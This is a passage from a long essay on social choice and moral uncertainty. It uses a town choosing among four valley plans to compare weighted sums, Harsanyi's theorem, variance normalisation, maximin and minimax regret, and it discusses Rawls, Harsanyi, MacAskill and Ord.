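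Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, separates several claims that philosophers have made under this heading. Two values are incompatible if nobody can fully realise both, as with Prosperity and Nature in one valley. They are incommensurable, in the sense Chang recommends, if they have no common unit. Two options are incomparable if neither is better, they aren't equally good, and no other positive relation of value holds between them. Incompatibility doesn't undermine the five standards, and it leaves room for compromise. Lacking a common unit is more serious, but it doesn't rule out comparison. Parfit (1991), in *Isaiah Berlin*, argues against John Gray's reading of Berlin that things without a precise common scale can still be roughly equal.

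The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives a common argument that such cases exist, using a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. The weighted sum can't represent this. With weights of 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20, the Dam and the Reserve tie at 51, so a footpath that added one point to the Dam would rank it above the Reserve.

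If the town's value systems have no common unit, the five standards fare differently:

- Average satisfaction loses its meaning. Doubling all of Nature's scores would raise the Reserve's average to 82 and leave the Dam's at 55, and no fact about values would show which scale was right.
- The floor survives if people can still judge that one value system is doing worse than another. It fails if they can't compare levels at all.
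- The minimum share survives because it compares each value system only with its own best score. But it needs a meaningful zero. If Equality's zero moves to its worst option, the Mixed plan gives Equality nothing, and no option gives every value system half.
- Proportional influence is unaffected, since it counts people and what they favour.
- Acceptability needs no scale, but compensation may not secure it. Joseph Raz's example in the Stanford entry is the indignation people feel when someone offers them money to leave their spouse for a month. Nature's residents might feel the same about a cash payment for the valley.

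Berlin accepted that practical compromises are necessary, but also thought a free society needs frontiers that nobody may cross. The need for frontiers supports a fixed floor more than it supports maximin, which raises the lowest score as far as possible even when no frontier is close to being crossed.

The council still has to choose. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that a machine choosing among undominated options must use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a human. One reply, which the Stanford entry attributes to Amartya Sen, is that a choice is justified as long as no alternative is better. On that view, the council could defend either the Dam or the Reserve. But this gives the losing side no reason to accept the choice.

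### Rules that win by their own standard

Any rule scores best on the standard it maximises. The weighted sum always has the highest average and maximin always has the highest minimum, so a council that chooses one of these standards has also chosen the rule that goes with it.

Sorensen and colleagues discuss a formula for combining a jury's ratings. It has one adjustable number, which sets how much the formula favours those who are worse off. At zero it gives the plain average, and as the number grows without limit it approaches the lowest score. If the town's 100 residents are the jury, their scores don't show where to set the number, but the setting changes which plan is selected. The formula selects the Dam at zero, switches to the Mixed plan between 0.1 and 0.2, and switches to Small works just below 8.

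A fair comparison therefore needs tests that no rule passes by definition. One such test is how well the rules perform when the weights are wrong. Suppose the true weights of Prosperity and Nature are 0.35 and 0.45, but the council's survey has swapped them. The weighted sum still selects the Dam, whose true average is 45, or 12 points below the Reserve's. Minimax regret selects the Mixed plan, which is only 7.5 points below the Reserve. Maximin selects Small works, which is 17.75 points below it, so ignoring the weights can lead to a worse choice than using incorrect ones.

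A decision rule can also be judged by a rival's standard, such as average satisfaction. Theorists do this by calculating the rule's distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average and the average the rule delivers. Conitzer and his co-authors instead compare rules for deciding several issues at once by standards that none of the rules directly maximises. A rule that puts the worst-off person first guarantees everyone at least what they could secure by going last if people took turns deciding issues. With n people, a rule that maximises the product of everyone's utilities guarantees only 1/n of that amount. But under the product rule, changing one decision is always enough to give any one person a proportional share, whereas for the worst-off rule they prove only that it is enough to give them half that share.

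Chandak and colleagues ran a similar comparison on data from the Moral Machine, a collection of people's judgements about ethical dilemmas. They trained a separate model on each country's responses and let the models vote on new dilemmas under proportional rules. Unless the countries agreed closely, voting spread satisfaction much more evenly than a single model trained on all the responses. The designers of proportional rules had a closely related aim, though the rules don't directly maximise evenness.

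The remaining test is whether the people affected accept the result. Evidence of this has to be separate from the information the decision rule used, because if the only evidence is the votes, the result of a majority vote will always look acceptable to a majority. Researchers can get separate evidence by asking people, including those who would lose out, which compromises they think are good.

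## The case for one weighted sum

The best-known defence of maximising a weighted sum derives the rule from the assumptions that people and societies should handle risk consistently and that a society should respect unanimous preferences. A council that uses the rule therefore need not assume from the start that average satisfaction is the right standard. Moral philosophers have defended the same formula for a single planner who is uncertain about morality, by comparing moral uncertainty with uncertainty about facts.

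### Harsanyi's theorem

The defence for societies relies on expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. The theory sets four axioms for ranking lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. The ranking must cover every pair of lotteries (completeness), and it must put A above C if it puts A above B and B above C (transitivity). Mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others must not change which of them is better (independence). If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery that mixes A and C must be better than B and another must be worse (continuity). If a ranking satisfies these axioms, each outcome can be given a number, called its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, such that one lottery ranks above another exactly when its expected utility, the average weighted by probability, is higher.

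These numbers come from choices about risk. Suppose a resident who holds Prosperity is indifferent between getting the Mixed plan for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the Dam and a 40 per cent chance of the Reserve. If the Dam has a utility of 100 and the Reserve 0, the Mixed plan has a utility of 60, as in the town's table. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit.

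Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, applied this theory to whole societies. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed population and a finite set of outcomes. It has three conditions:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms.
2. Society's ranking satisfies them too.
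3. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does society. If someone also finds it better, society ranks it higher.

It follows that society ranks lotteries by the expected value of

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

where uᵢ(x) is person i's utility from outcome x, each weight aᵢ is positive, and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. Harsanyi's original paper assumed only that society is indifferent whenever everyone is, which still produces a sum but allows weights that aren't positive.

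Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and a coconut is the worst outcome for both, with a utility of zero. Under one lottery, a coin toss decides whether they both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. Under another, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Ann has an even chance of an apple in either case, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Since neither of them prefers one lottery to the other, society must be indifferent as well. Society's utility for a lottery is the average of its utilities for the outcomes, so

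½W(apple, strawberry) + ½W(coconut, coconut) = ½W(apple, coconut) + ½W(coconut, strawberry)

If we set society's utility for two coconuts at zero and double both sides, the value of serving both people equals the value of serving Ann alone plus the value of serving Bob alone. When only Ann's fruit varies, society must rank lotteries as she does, so her part of the total is her utility multiplied by a constant, her weight. The same is true of Bob. The social total is a sum because expected utility is itself a sum, in which each outcome's utility is multiplied by its probability.

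The town's residents must share one valley, unlike Ann and Bob, who can receive separate fruit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem still holds in such cases, although more than one set of weights may then fit the same social ranking. The theorem's conditions don't allow the council to prefer Small works to both the Dam and the Reserve. The axioms would then require it to prefer Small works to a coin toss between the Dam and the Reserve, but every resident prefers the toss. The theorem doesn't exclude the other three options. For example, weights of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 give the Mixed plan a total of 54, against 52.5 for the Dam and 48 for the Reserve.

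### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem permits three of the four plans, so the council can't use it alone to choose which to build. As Greaves explains, it establishes at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Each person's utilities come from that person's own choices, so they don't show whether Ann's apple matters more than Bob's strawberry. If we double Ann's utilities and halve her weight, W stays the same.

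Giving everyone equal weight requires a further assumption. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Combined with the theorem, this principle implies that everyone's utility can be measured on one scale and counted equally. But the council can apply it only if it can judge whether one resident is as well off as another.

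Harsanyi also had a separate argument, in which an impartial observer chooses a plan for the valley knowing only that she is equally likely to be any resident, with that resident's tastes and circumstances. When she imagines being a particular resident, she must rank lotteries as that resident does. If she also satisfies the axioms, she will rank the plans by a weighted sum. In a town of 100 residents, she has a 45 per cent chance of holding Prosperity, 35 per cent of holding Nature and 20 per cent of holding Equality, so the Dam gives her an expected score of 55. The equal chances explain why the shares of residents serve as weights, but she still has to decide whether 100 points to a Nature resident is worth as much as 100 points to a Prosperity resident. The political philosopher John Rawls used a similar device but had his choosers follow maximin, a rule that Harsanyi attacked.

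The conditions may also be stronger than they look. The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* applies the same reasoning to holidays judged on remoteness and duration. It describes an agency that sells lotteries between holidays, and defines a lottery's remoteness and duration as the averages across its prizes. If two further assumptions hold, a holiday's value must equal its remoteness plus its duration. The same conclusion follows whether remoteness is measured in kilometres or in the logarithm of kilometres, but the two resulting formulas can't both be right. The post traces the problem to a strong assumption that no single premise states, namely that the value of an average holiday equals the average value of the holidays.

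Harsanyi's argument is helped by one difference between people and holidays: a person's own ranking of lotteries determines their utility scale, except for its zero and unit, while the scale for remoteness is a convention. But the theorem still makes the demanding assumption that society must respect unanimity about lotteries as well as about outcomes. Ann and Bob always fare equally well under the first coin toss, whereas the second is certain to leave one of them with a coconut and the other without. Someone who values equality of results could prefer the first toss even though neither Ann nor Bob does. A supporter of the theorem can reply that a society with this preference would be promoting a pattern of distribution rather than anyone's interests. Unanimity about lotteries is also less persuasive when people agree only because they hold different beliefs about the facts.

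Many people are too unsure of their values to rank every pair of lotteries. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, represent each person by a set of utility functions, and the person judges one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set agrees. They require that if nobody judges one lottery at least as good as another, society doesn't either. They also assume that there are two outcomes that everyone's functions rank the same way. Then, for any choice of one function from each person's set, society's set must contain a weighted sum of the chosen functions. Society's set therefore still contains weighted sums when people are unsure of their values, but it may contain many, and society may be unable to rank some options.

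### Treating moral doubt like any other doubt

*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends the weighted sum for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The defense covers only theories whose scores are numerical and comparable. Its main argument is that the right way to decide under uncertainty doesn't normally depend on what the uncertainty is about. People don't need one decision theory for biology and another for everything else, so an exception for morality would be arbitrary.

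MacAskill and Ord argue that it makes sense to speak of the chance that a moral theory is true, even if moral truths, unlike tomorrow's weather, couldn't have been otherwise. Mathematical truths couldn't have been otherwise either, yet someone who hasn't worked out the 1,000th digit of pi can reasonably give a 10 per cent credence to its being a 7, and should pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is.

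MacAskill and Ord add that people may not know whether their doubt is factual or moral. In one example, Sophie is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. Her doubt may be factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about what it takes to be a person in the moral sense. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, Sophie might have to find out which she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken, which MacAskill and Ord find bizarre.

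The analogy supports treating factual and moral doubt alike, which isn't quite the same as supporting the weighted sum. MacAskill and Ord accept that if the right theory of factual risk departed from expected utility, the right theory of moral risk should depart from it in the same way. A planner who would use maximin for floods of unknown probability can therefore accept their argument and use maximin for values too. MacAskill and colleagues mention a similar position on factual uncertainty, in which the chooser maximises expected value when credences are determinate and uses maximin when they have no idea what their credences should be. The argument supports the weighted sum when a planner has credences worth using and sees no reason to treat risk differently.

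### Stakes and favourite theories

The weighted sum accounts for how much is at stake under each theory. MacAskill and Ord illustrate this with Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries are obliged to give away much of their income. They estimate that $3,400 can do as much good as saving a child's life. If Singer is right, refusing to give is gravely wrong. If he isn't, giving is a slight mistake, because the money could have benefited the giver or the giver's family. If the grave wrong is at least ten times the size of the slight one, a credence of 10 per cent in Singer's view makes giving the right choice. If it is less than 100 times the size, a credence below 1 per cent is not enough. Under this rule, doubt alone doesn't create a duty to give, since the answer depends on both the credence and the stakes.

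My Favorite Theory ignores the stakes, and it switched the planner's choice to the Reserve when Prosperity was split in two. The split does not change the weighted sum if both halves have the same scores, because their credences still add up to 0.45.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman tried to repair My Favorite Theory by counting two moral theories as one if the chooser is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and Ord reply with the case of Tracy, who must choose between a larger total benefit distributed unequally and a slightly smaller one distributed equally. She has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total, and 98 per cent in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Because she doesn't know exactly how much extra weight to give, she splits the 98 per cent equally among 98 versions of prioritarianism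 that disagree only in very rare cases. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, so under the repaired rule she should choose the larger total, even though she is 98 per cent sure that this is wrong.

A related rule, My Favorite Option, picks whichever option is most likely to be the right one. In the town, it would select the Reserve, because the theories that rank it first have a combined credence of 55 per cent. Splitting Prosperity does not change the result, but this rule too ignores stakes. Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?* shows that ignoring stakes can leave every theory worse off over a series of decisions. Suppose that three theories are equally likely, and that each of three decisions offers a choice between one point for each of two theories and ten points for the third. The third theory is a different one each time. My Favorite Option favours the two theories in every decision,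 so each theory finishes with 2 points. A rule that took account of stakes would have chosen the other option every time and given each theory 10, so if the theories were people, all of them would have been better off.

### Multiplying Equality by ten

Taking account of stakes requires a common scale, and the town's choice depends on which one the council uses. Multiplying all of Equality's scores by ten doesn't change how Equality ranks the options, but it raises the Reserve's total to 155 and the Dam's only to 145.

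| How the council sets the scales | Dam | Reserve | Mixed plan | Small works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as given | 55 | 47 | 50.5 | 38.75 |
| Equality multiplied by ten | 145 | 155 | 104.5 | 119.75 |
| Equal variance across the four plans | 78.7 | 76.3 | 65.1 | 60.4 |
| Equal variance after adding a waste dump | 92.5 | 117.4 | 85.7 | 82.7 |

The Reserve scores higher than the Dam once the multiplier passes five, so the planner has to know roughly how much a point of Equality is worth in points of Prosperity. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison. The planner doesn't need to know how the two theories' zero points compare, because adding a constant to all of Equality's scores wouldn't change the choice.

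MacAskill and Ord say they know of no completely plausible general method for making these comparisons, but they think some cases are easy. They imagine a variant of utilitarianism that counts everyone's well-being except Richard Nixon's. It values everyone else's well-being just as ordinary utilitarianism does, so the two theories share a unit. In the same way, Prosperity and Equality might treat a family's loss of its home as equally bad and differ only in how much the distribution of such losses matters. But two theories may have no such judgement in common. MacAskill and Ord suggest that total-welfare and average-welfare utilitarianism may be such a pair, and say that their rule doesn't apply where no comparison is possible.

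### When a small credence takes over

A theory with very high stakes can determine the choice even if the planner gives it very little credence. Suppose the planner gives 1 per cent credence to the view that damming the river at all is sacrilege, and reduces the other credences proportionally. The Dam leads the Reserve by about eight points on the remaining theories. If the Dam and the Mixed plan score 800 points below the other two options on the new view, the Reserve wins. At a credence of 0.1 per cent, the gap would have to be about 8,000 points to produce the same result.

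Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. In MacAskill and Ord's example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that would mildly harm someone. He is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism, on which lying is 9.9 points better. His remaining 1 per cent credence is in an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If a lie is infinitely bad on that theory, the expected value of lying is minus infinity and Doug has to let the ten people die. If he also has some credence in a theory on which failing to save them is infinitely bad, both options have an expected value of minus infinity. If the sums also include infinite goods, the totals are undefined.

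Doug could avoid the problem by giving absolutism no credence, but MacAskill and Ord think this would be overconfident because philosophers such as Kant may have held the view. They reply mainly that infinite stakes cause the same problem under factual uncertainty, as when someone gives a tiny credence to an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter. This defends the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty, but it doesn't give a planner a way to decide.

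MacAskill and Ord also suggest choosing a different common unit. Doug's theories could agree on how bad a lie is instead of on how good it is to save a life. Absolutism would then treat lives as infinitesimally important, and lying would be the best option. If Doug is unsure which unit is right, he should lie as long as his credence in utilitarianism on the lie-based scale is at least a ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. But a small credence in that scale can then determine what he should do, even though MacAskill and Ord admit that the life-based comparison seems more natural.

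Fanaticism can also arise among residents, because a council that accepts reported scores could let one resident's claim of an enormous loss outweigh everybody else. Capping the scores would prevent this, but it would also limit the claim of a resident who really does have far more to lose.

### Giving every theory an equal spread

Variance normalisation avoids direct comparisons between theories. It rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean), then takes the weighted sum. MacAskill has defended it as a way of giving each theory influence in proportion to its credence. Multiplying Equality's scores by ten no longer affects the result, because the rescaled scores are the same either way. In the table above, which uses Prosperity's unit, the Dam wins by 2.4 points instead of the original eight.

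The method gives Equality more influence because its original scores were close together. This is appropriate if the narrow range was an accident of measurement. But if the valley really is a minor matter by Equality's standards, the method exaggerates its importance, and the planner loses the sensitivity to stakes that made the weighted sum attractive.

The method can also make the choice depend on options that nobody would pick. Suppose someone proposes a waste dump in the valley, which all three value systems rank last, with scores of −100 for Prosperity, −10 for Nature and 20 for Equality. Prosperity's variance grows the most, so the method shrinks its other scores relative to those of the other two systems, and the Reserve beats the Dam by 25 points. Tarsney describes a more extreme case with a million options, of which only 100 are serious according to all ten theories. One theory scores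 all the bad options equally, while the other nine rank them in fine detail. As a result, that one theory almost completely determines the choice between the good options, even if its credence is just 1 per cent.

The planner could instead calculate the variance over every option anyone might ever face. A new proposal would then not change the variance. But someone would have to decide how much each possible option counts towards the average, and for some theories the variance may not exist.

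### Theories that only rank

Theories that only rank the options, or only sort them into permissible and impermissible, have no scores to rescale. Tarsney calls this the problem of structural diversity and discusses three ways to deal with it.

One approach is to add the missing structure. MacAskill has proposed giving each option a point for every option the theory ranks below it, subtracting a point for every option ranked above it, and then applying variance normalisation. Tarsney objects that this invents information the theory doesn't contain and would be hard to extend to theories with, say, several separate dimensions of value.

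Another approach is to use only the information that all the theories provide. If one theory only ranks options, the planner uses only the rankings from the others. This avoids inventing information, but the planner ignores the stakes even under theories that measure them, which leads to losses like those in Tarsney's three decisions.

Tarsney tentatively prefers a two-stage compromise. The planner first uses the weighted sum to combine the theories whose scores are comparable, then combines the result with the remaining theories by a rule that needs less information. Suppose Nature ranks the plans without scoring them. Prosperity and Equality together give the Dam 55 points and the Mixed plan 33, with the others further behind. In the second stage, the pair counts as a single view that favours the Dam, and its weight of 0.65 is enough to outvote Nature.

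A planner who is unsure which theory is right can accept this, but Equality's residents may not. They and Nature's residents, who together make up a majority of the town, prefer the Reserve to the Dam. The two-stage method counts Equality's 20 per cent in favour of the Dam only because Equality's scores are comparable with Prosperity's.

### Fair chances

Greaves lists the economist Peter Diamond among those who questioned whether a social ranking should satisfy the expected utility axioms. Diamond's 1967 objection concerns fairness. If the Dam and the Reserve tie under the weights, the axioms require the council to be indifferent between choosing either one outright and tossing a coin between them. Diamond would say the toss is better because it gives both sides a chance.

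Defenders of the axioms can count the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome. A Reserve that the council imposed and a Reserve that won a fair toss would then be different outcomes with different scores, and the council could prefer the toss without breaking any axiom. But the axioms rule out very little if one may always redescribe outcomes this way. The council would also have to work out how many points a fair chance is worth to each resident, which the town's table doesn't record.

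One of Harsanyi's arguments doesn't use lotteries. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace it to Marcus Fleming, who in 1952 started from the principle that if two outcomes differ only in their effects on two people, which one is better doesn't depend on how well off everyone else is. With at least three people and some technical conditions, this principle also leads to a sum. The argument avoids Diamond's objection, but an egalitarian can reject the principle, because whether a benefit to one person increases inequality depends on how well off the others are.

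### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up well-being, whereas the theorem adds up numbers derived from choices about risk and does not show that the two are the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the difference with two people who could have 5 units of well-being each, or 10 and 0. Both outcomes total 10 units, but if utility is the square root of well-being, the equal outcome has a total utility of about 4.5 and the unequal one about 3.2.

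The difference also affects the town's choice. If the table measures well-being and utility is its square root, the weighted sum of utilities is 7.1 for the Mixed plan and 5.9 for the Dam. Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with either result, but it ties a society's attitude to inequality to its members' attitude to risk. If the residents would rather have 50 points for certain than an even chance of 100 or nothing, the sum of their utilities will favour compromise. If they are neutral about such gambles, how the points are spread will not affect the sum.

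Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, but not whether one improvement was precisely twice as large as another. Harsanyi was therefore free to use choices about risk to make the term precise, and Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory, but does not accept that the reply based on it succeeds.

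According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), economists who already opposed utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's criticism without examining it further, and those who used utilitarian formulas made little effort to answer it. Greaves's reply may justify keeping the word "utilitarianism", but the council still has to decide what its table should measure. Which plan comes out best can depend on whether the table is based on choices about risk or on some other measure of well-being.

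### Separate lives

Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism doesn't take seriously the distinction between persons. A person can sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later, because the same person suffers the pain and enjoys the health. Utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, where one person may bear the loss while another gets the gain. If the town builds the Dam, the residents who hold Prosperity get 100 points, but those points do nothing for the residents who hold Nature.

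Harsanyi's supporters can partly answer this. His theorem bases the social ranking entirely on individual rankings and gives each person a positive weight, so it doesn't assume that society is one large person with interests of its own. But a positive weight doesn't guarantee anyone a tolerable result, and the unanimity condition doesn't apply to the Dam and the Reserve because the residents disagree about them.

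According to the argument from equal chances, someone who didn't know which resident they would be might accept a 35 per cent risk of getting nothing in return for a higher expected score. But the residents do know who they are, and those who hold Nature never accepted that risk. Rawls's objection has much less force against a planner who uses expected choiceworthiness for a private decision, because moral theories aren't people and only the planner bears the risk of being wrong.

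## Rules that guard against the worst case

The weights that favour the Dam may be wrong, and even if they are right, the Dam gives 35 residents nothing. Robust rules are meant to address both worries. Maximin, the best-known robust rule, applies the same calculation to each, but the arguments for using it differ.

### Three robust rules

Suppose a postal survey of the town finds the earlier weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, but a doorstep survey finds 0.35 for Prosperity and 0.45 for Nature. The council can't tell which survey is right.

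| | Dam | Reserve | Mixed plan | Small works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, postal survey | 55 | 47 | 50.5 | 38.75 |
| Weighted sum, doorstep survey | 45 | 57 | 49.5 | 39.25 |
| Lowest sum under the two surveys | 45 | 47 | 49.5 | 38.75 |
| Largest shortfall under the two surveys | 12 | 8 | 7.5 | 17.75 |
| Lowest sum under any weights | 0 | 0 | 30 | 35 |
| Largest shortfall under any weights | 100 | 100 | 50 | 65 |

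Maximin finds each option's lowest weighted sum across the weightings being considered and selects the option whose lowest sum is highest. Minimax regret measures how far each option's sum falls short of the best available sum under each weighting, and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the council considers only the two surveys' weights, both rules select the Mixed plan. If it thinks any weights are possible, maximin selects Small works, while minimax regret still selects the Mixed plan.

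*Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) reviews another use of minimax regret, in software that learns what a person wants. The program considers every utility function the person might have and recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. If that regret is too large, the program asks for more information about the person's preferences, which narrows the set of possible utility functions. A council torn between two surveys could similarly commission a third.

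Satisficing means looking for an option that is good enough. The council sets a threshold and chooses the option that meets it in the most cases. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes an example based on Boston's water supply. Analysts set a target of 95 per cent reliability and worked backwards to find the climates in which the reservoirs would miss it. They didn't need a detailed forecast, but their method doesn't account for how far a plan beats or misses the target.

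If the town council wants as many residents as possible to reach the threshold, any of the four plans can win, depending on where the threshold is set.

| Threshold | Plan that satisfies most residents | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | Mixed plan or Small works | 100% |
| 31 to 35 | Small works | 100% |
| 36 to 50 | Mixed plan | 80% |
| 51 to 60 | Reserve | 55% |
| 61 to 100 | Dam | 45% |

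### When doubt and priority for the worst served coincide

With no information about the weights, an option's worst weighted sum is simply its lowest score. To prove this, let the scores be s₁ to sₙ, let m be the lowest of them, and let the weights w₁ to wₙ be non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Then:

w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ w₁m + … + wₙm = m

The sum equals m when the lowest-scoring value system has all the weight.

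A planner who thinks any weights are possible, and judges each option by its worst case, will rank the options exactly as a council would if it gave absolute priority to the worst-served value system. A similar result holds for minimax regret. One option's lead over another is a weighted average of its leads under the separate value systems, so it is largest when one value system has all the weight. An option's largest shortfall across all possible weights is therefore its largest shortfall under any single value system.

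This is the clearest case in which a rule for handling doubt also protects a minority. But doubt about the weights justifies favouring the worst served only if we also assume caution. An equally ignorant planner could instead give the three value systems equal weight and choose the Reserve. The argument for favouring the worst served also requires total doubt about the weights.

New evidence also affects the two positions differently. If the council learns that the postal survey is right, the doubtful planner has only one weighting left to consider, so maximin becomes the ordinary weighted sum, which selects the Dam. Someone who gives priority to the worst served would still choose Small works, because that moral view doesn't depend on the survey.

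In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things", and says that he will defend the first without relying on the second. The proof shows that they can have the same formula, but it doesn't justify either.

### Between the sum and the minimum

The council can also mix the weighted sum with the lowest score:

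(1 − e) × weighted sum + e × lowest score

Here e is a number between 0 and 1. The Dam ranks first if e is below about 0.13, the Mixed plan from there to about 0.70, and Small works above that. The Reserve never ranks first, because its lowest score equals the Dam's and its weighted sum is lower.

This mixture is a form of maximin. Suppose the planner trusts the postal survey for 80 per cent of the weight and has no idea where the other 20 per cent belongs. By the proof above, an option scores worst when all of that 20 per cent goes to the value system that rates it lowest, which gives the formula with e at 0.2. Prosperity's weight could then be anything from 0.36 to 0.56. The council can therefore read e as either the amount of doubt about the weights or the priority given to the worst served. Modest doubt is enough to give up the Dam, but justifying Small works takes a great deal.

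In 1951, Leonid Hurwicz proposed a related mixture that combines an option's best and worst outcomes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that it is for choices where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. Since the rule uses no weights, it can't rank the Dam above or below the Reserve, because both have a best score of 100 and a worst score of 0.

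### What robustness costs

Choosing the Mixed plan over the Dam lowers average satisfaction by 4.5 points if the postal survey is right and raises it by 4.5 points if the doorstep survey is right.

The trade-off looks worse once the Reserve is included, because the Reserve's largest shortfall is 8 points, only half a point more than the Mixed plan's. If the council can say how likely each survey is to be right, the Mixed plan never has the highest expected total. The Dam has the highest if the doorstep survey has less than a 40 per cent chance of being right, and the Reserve has the highest if the chance is greater. At exactly 40 per cent, the Dam and the Reserve tie at 51, and the Mixed plan has 50.1.

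A council that chooses the Mixed plan therefore needs another reason. It might be unable to put even a rough probability on the surveys. Or it might think it fair that the plan gives every value system at least 30 points, a reason that would remain if the surveys agreed.

### Rawls and Harsanyi

Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or social position. He argued that they would follow maximin and judge each society by how its least advantaged members fare, a standard he called the difference principle. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) accepted the thought experiment but argued against maximin.

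Harsanyi asks the reader to imagine living in New York and choosing between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. Since death is worse than a dull job, maximin requires staying in New York, however unlikely a crash is. Someone who always reasoned this way could never cross a street. Harsanyi argues that the rule goes wrong by making behaviour depend entirely on the worst possibility, regardless of its probability.

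He adds that nobody can avoid using probabilities. If you can choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins an election and getting $100 if the candidate loses, your choice shows which result you consider at least as likely as the other. In his view, people who follow maximin act as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain.

That last claim isn't quite right. The Dam does worst if Nature is correct, the Mixed plan if Equality is, and Small works if Prosperity is. No single set of credences selects Small works, so the planner would have to change credences from one option to the next to reach maximin's choice. Maximin therefore departs from expected utility theory rather than applying it very pessimistically. This would probably not have reassured Harsanyi, who regarded the theory's axioms as compelling.

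The job example concerns choice under uncertainty, so it doesn't refute a council that knows its residents' values and gives priority to the worst served. Harsanyi has other examples against that position. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. But whichever patient goes untreated dies now, so maximin ranks the two choices equally if we compare how long each patient has left to live. Rawls's preferred tie-breaking rule, which looks next at the second-worst-off person, would save the healthy patient.

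Another of Harsanyi's examples is harder to answer. In it, everyone's material needs are met, and society can spend a surplus either on teaching mathematics to someone with an exceptional gift and passion for it or on training that would slightly benefit a person with a severe intellectual disability. The difference principle favours the training, however small the benefit and however great the other person's loss. Moving the town from the Mixed plan to Small works has a similar effect. The lowest score rises from 30 to 35, and the 20 Equality residents gain 15 points each, but the 45 Prosperity residents lose 25 each and the 35 Nature residents lose 10 each.

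Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic structure of society and not for doctors or universities. Harsanyi found this reply inept because governments also have to divide medical staff between the patients who would benefit most and those who are most hopelessly ill. He also asked how many people a decision must affect before different moral principles apply to it.

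Rawls's reply is better if the relevant difference is what people stand to lose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thought the people behind the veil would choose principles that secure equal basic rights and a guaranteed minimum. These people have much stronger reasons for caution when their liberty is at risk than when they are choosing between floors of 30 and 35 points. Like Berlin's frontiers, though, this argument supports a fixed floor more than it supports maximin.

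Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls excluded probabilities to represent autonomy and reciprocity between persons, while Harsanyi used equal probabilities to represent an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. On this reading, their disagreement was never mainly about decision theory, so the council can't settle the matter by working out which rule is more rational under uncertainty.

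Even Harsanyi recommended maximin as an approximation in studies of taxation, because it requires less detailed comparison of different people's utilities. He expected it to agree with utilitarianism in most situations.

### Small groups, scales and unwanted options

Maximin gives great power to whoever decides which views to count, because adding a view held by one person can change the result. Suppose one of the hundred residents holds a fourth value system, Heritage, which scores the Dam and the Reserve at 50, the Mixed plan at 20 and Small works at 10. Maximin would then select the Mixed plan instead of Small works. If Heritage instead scored the Mixed plan and Small works at zero, all four options would have a lowest score of zero, and Rawls's tie-breaking rule would select the Reserve.

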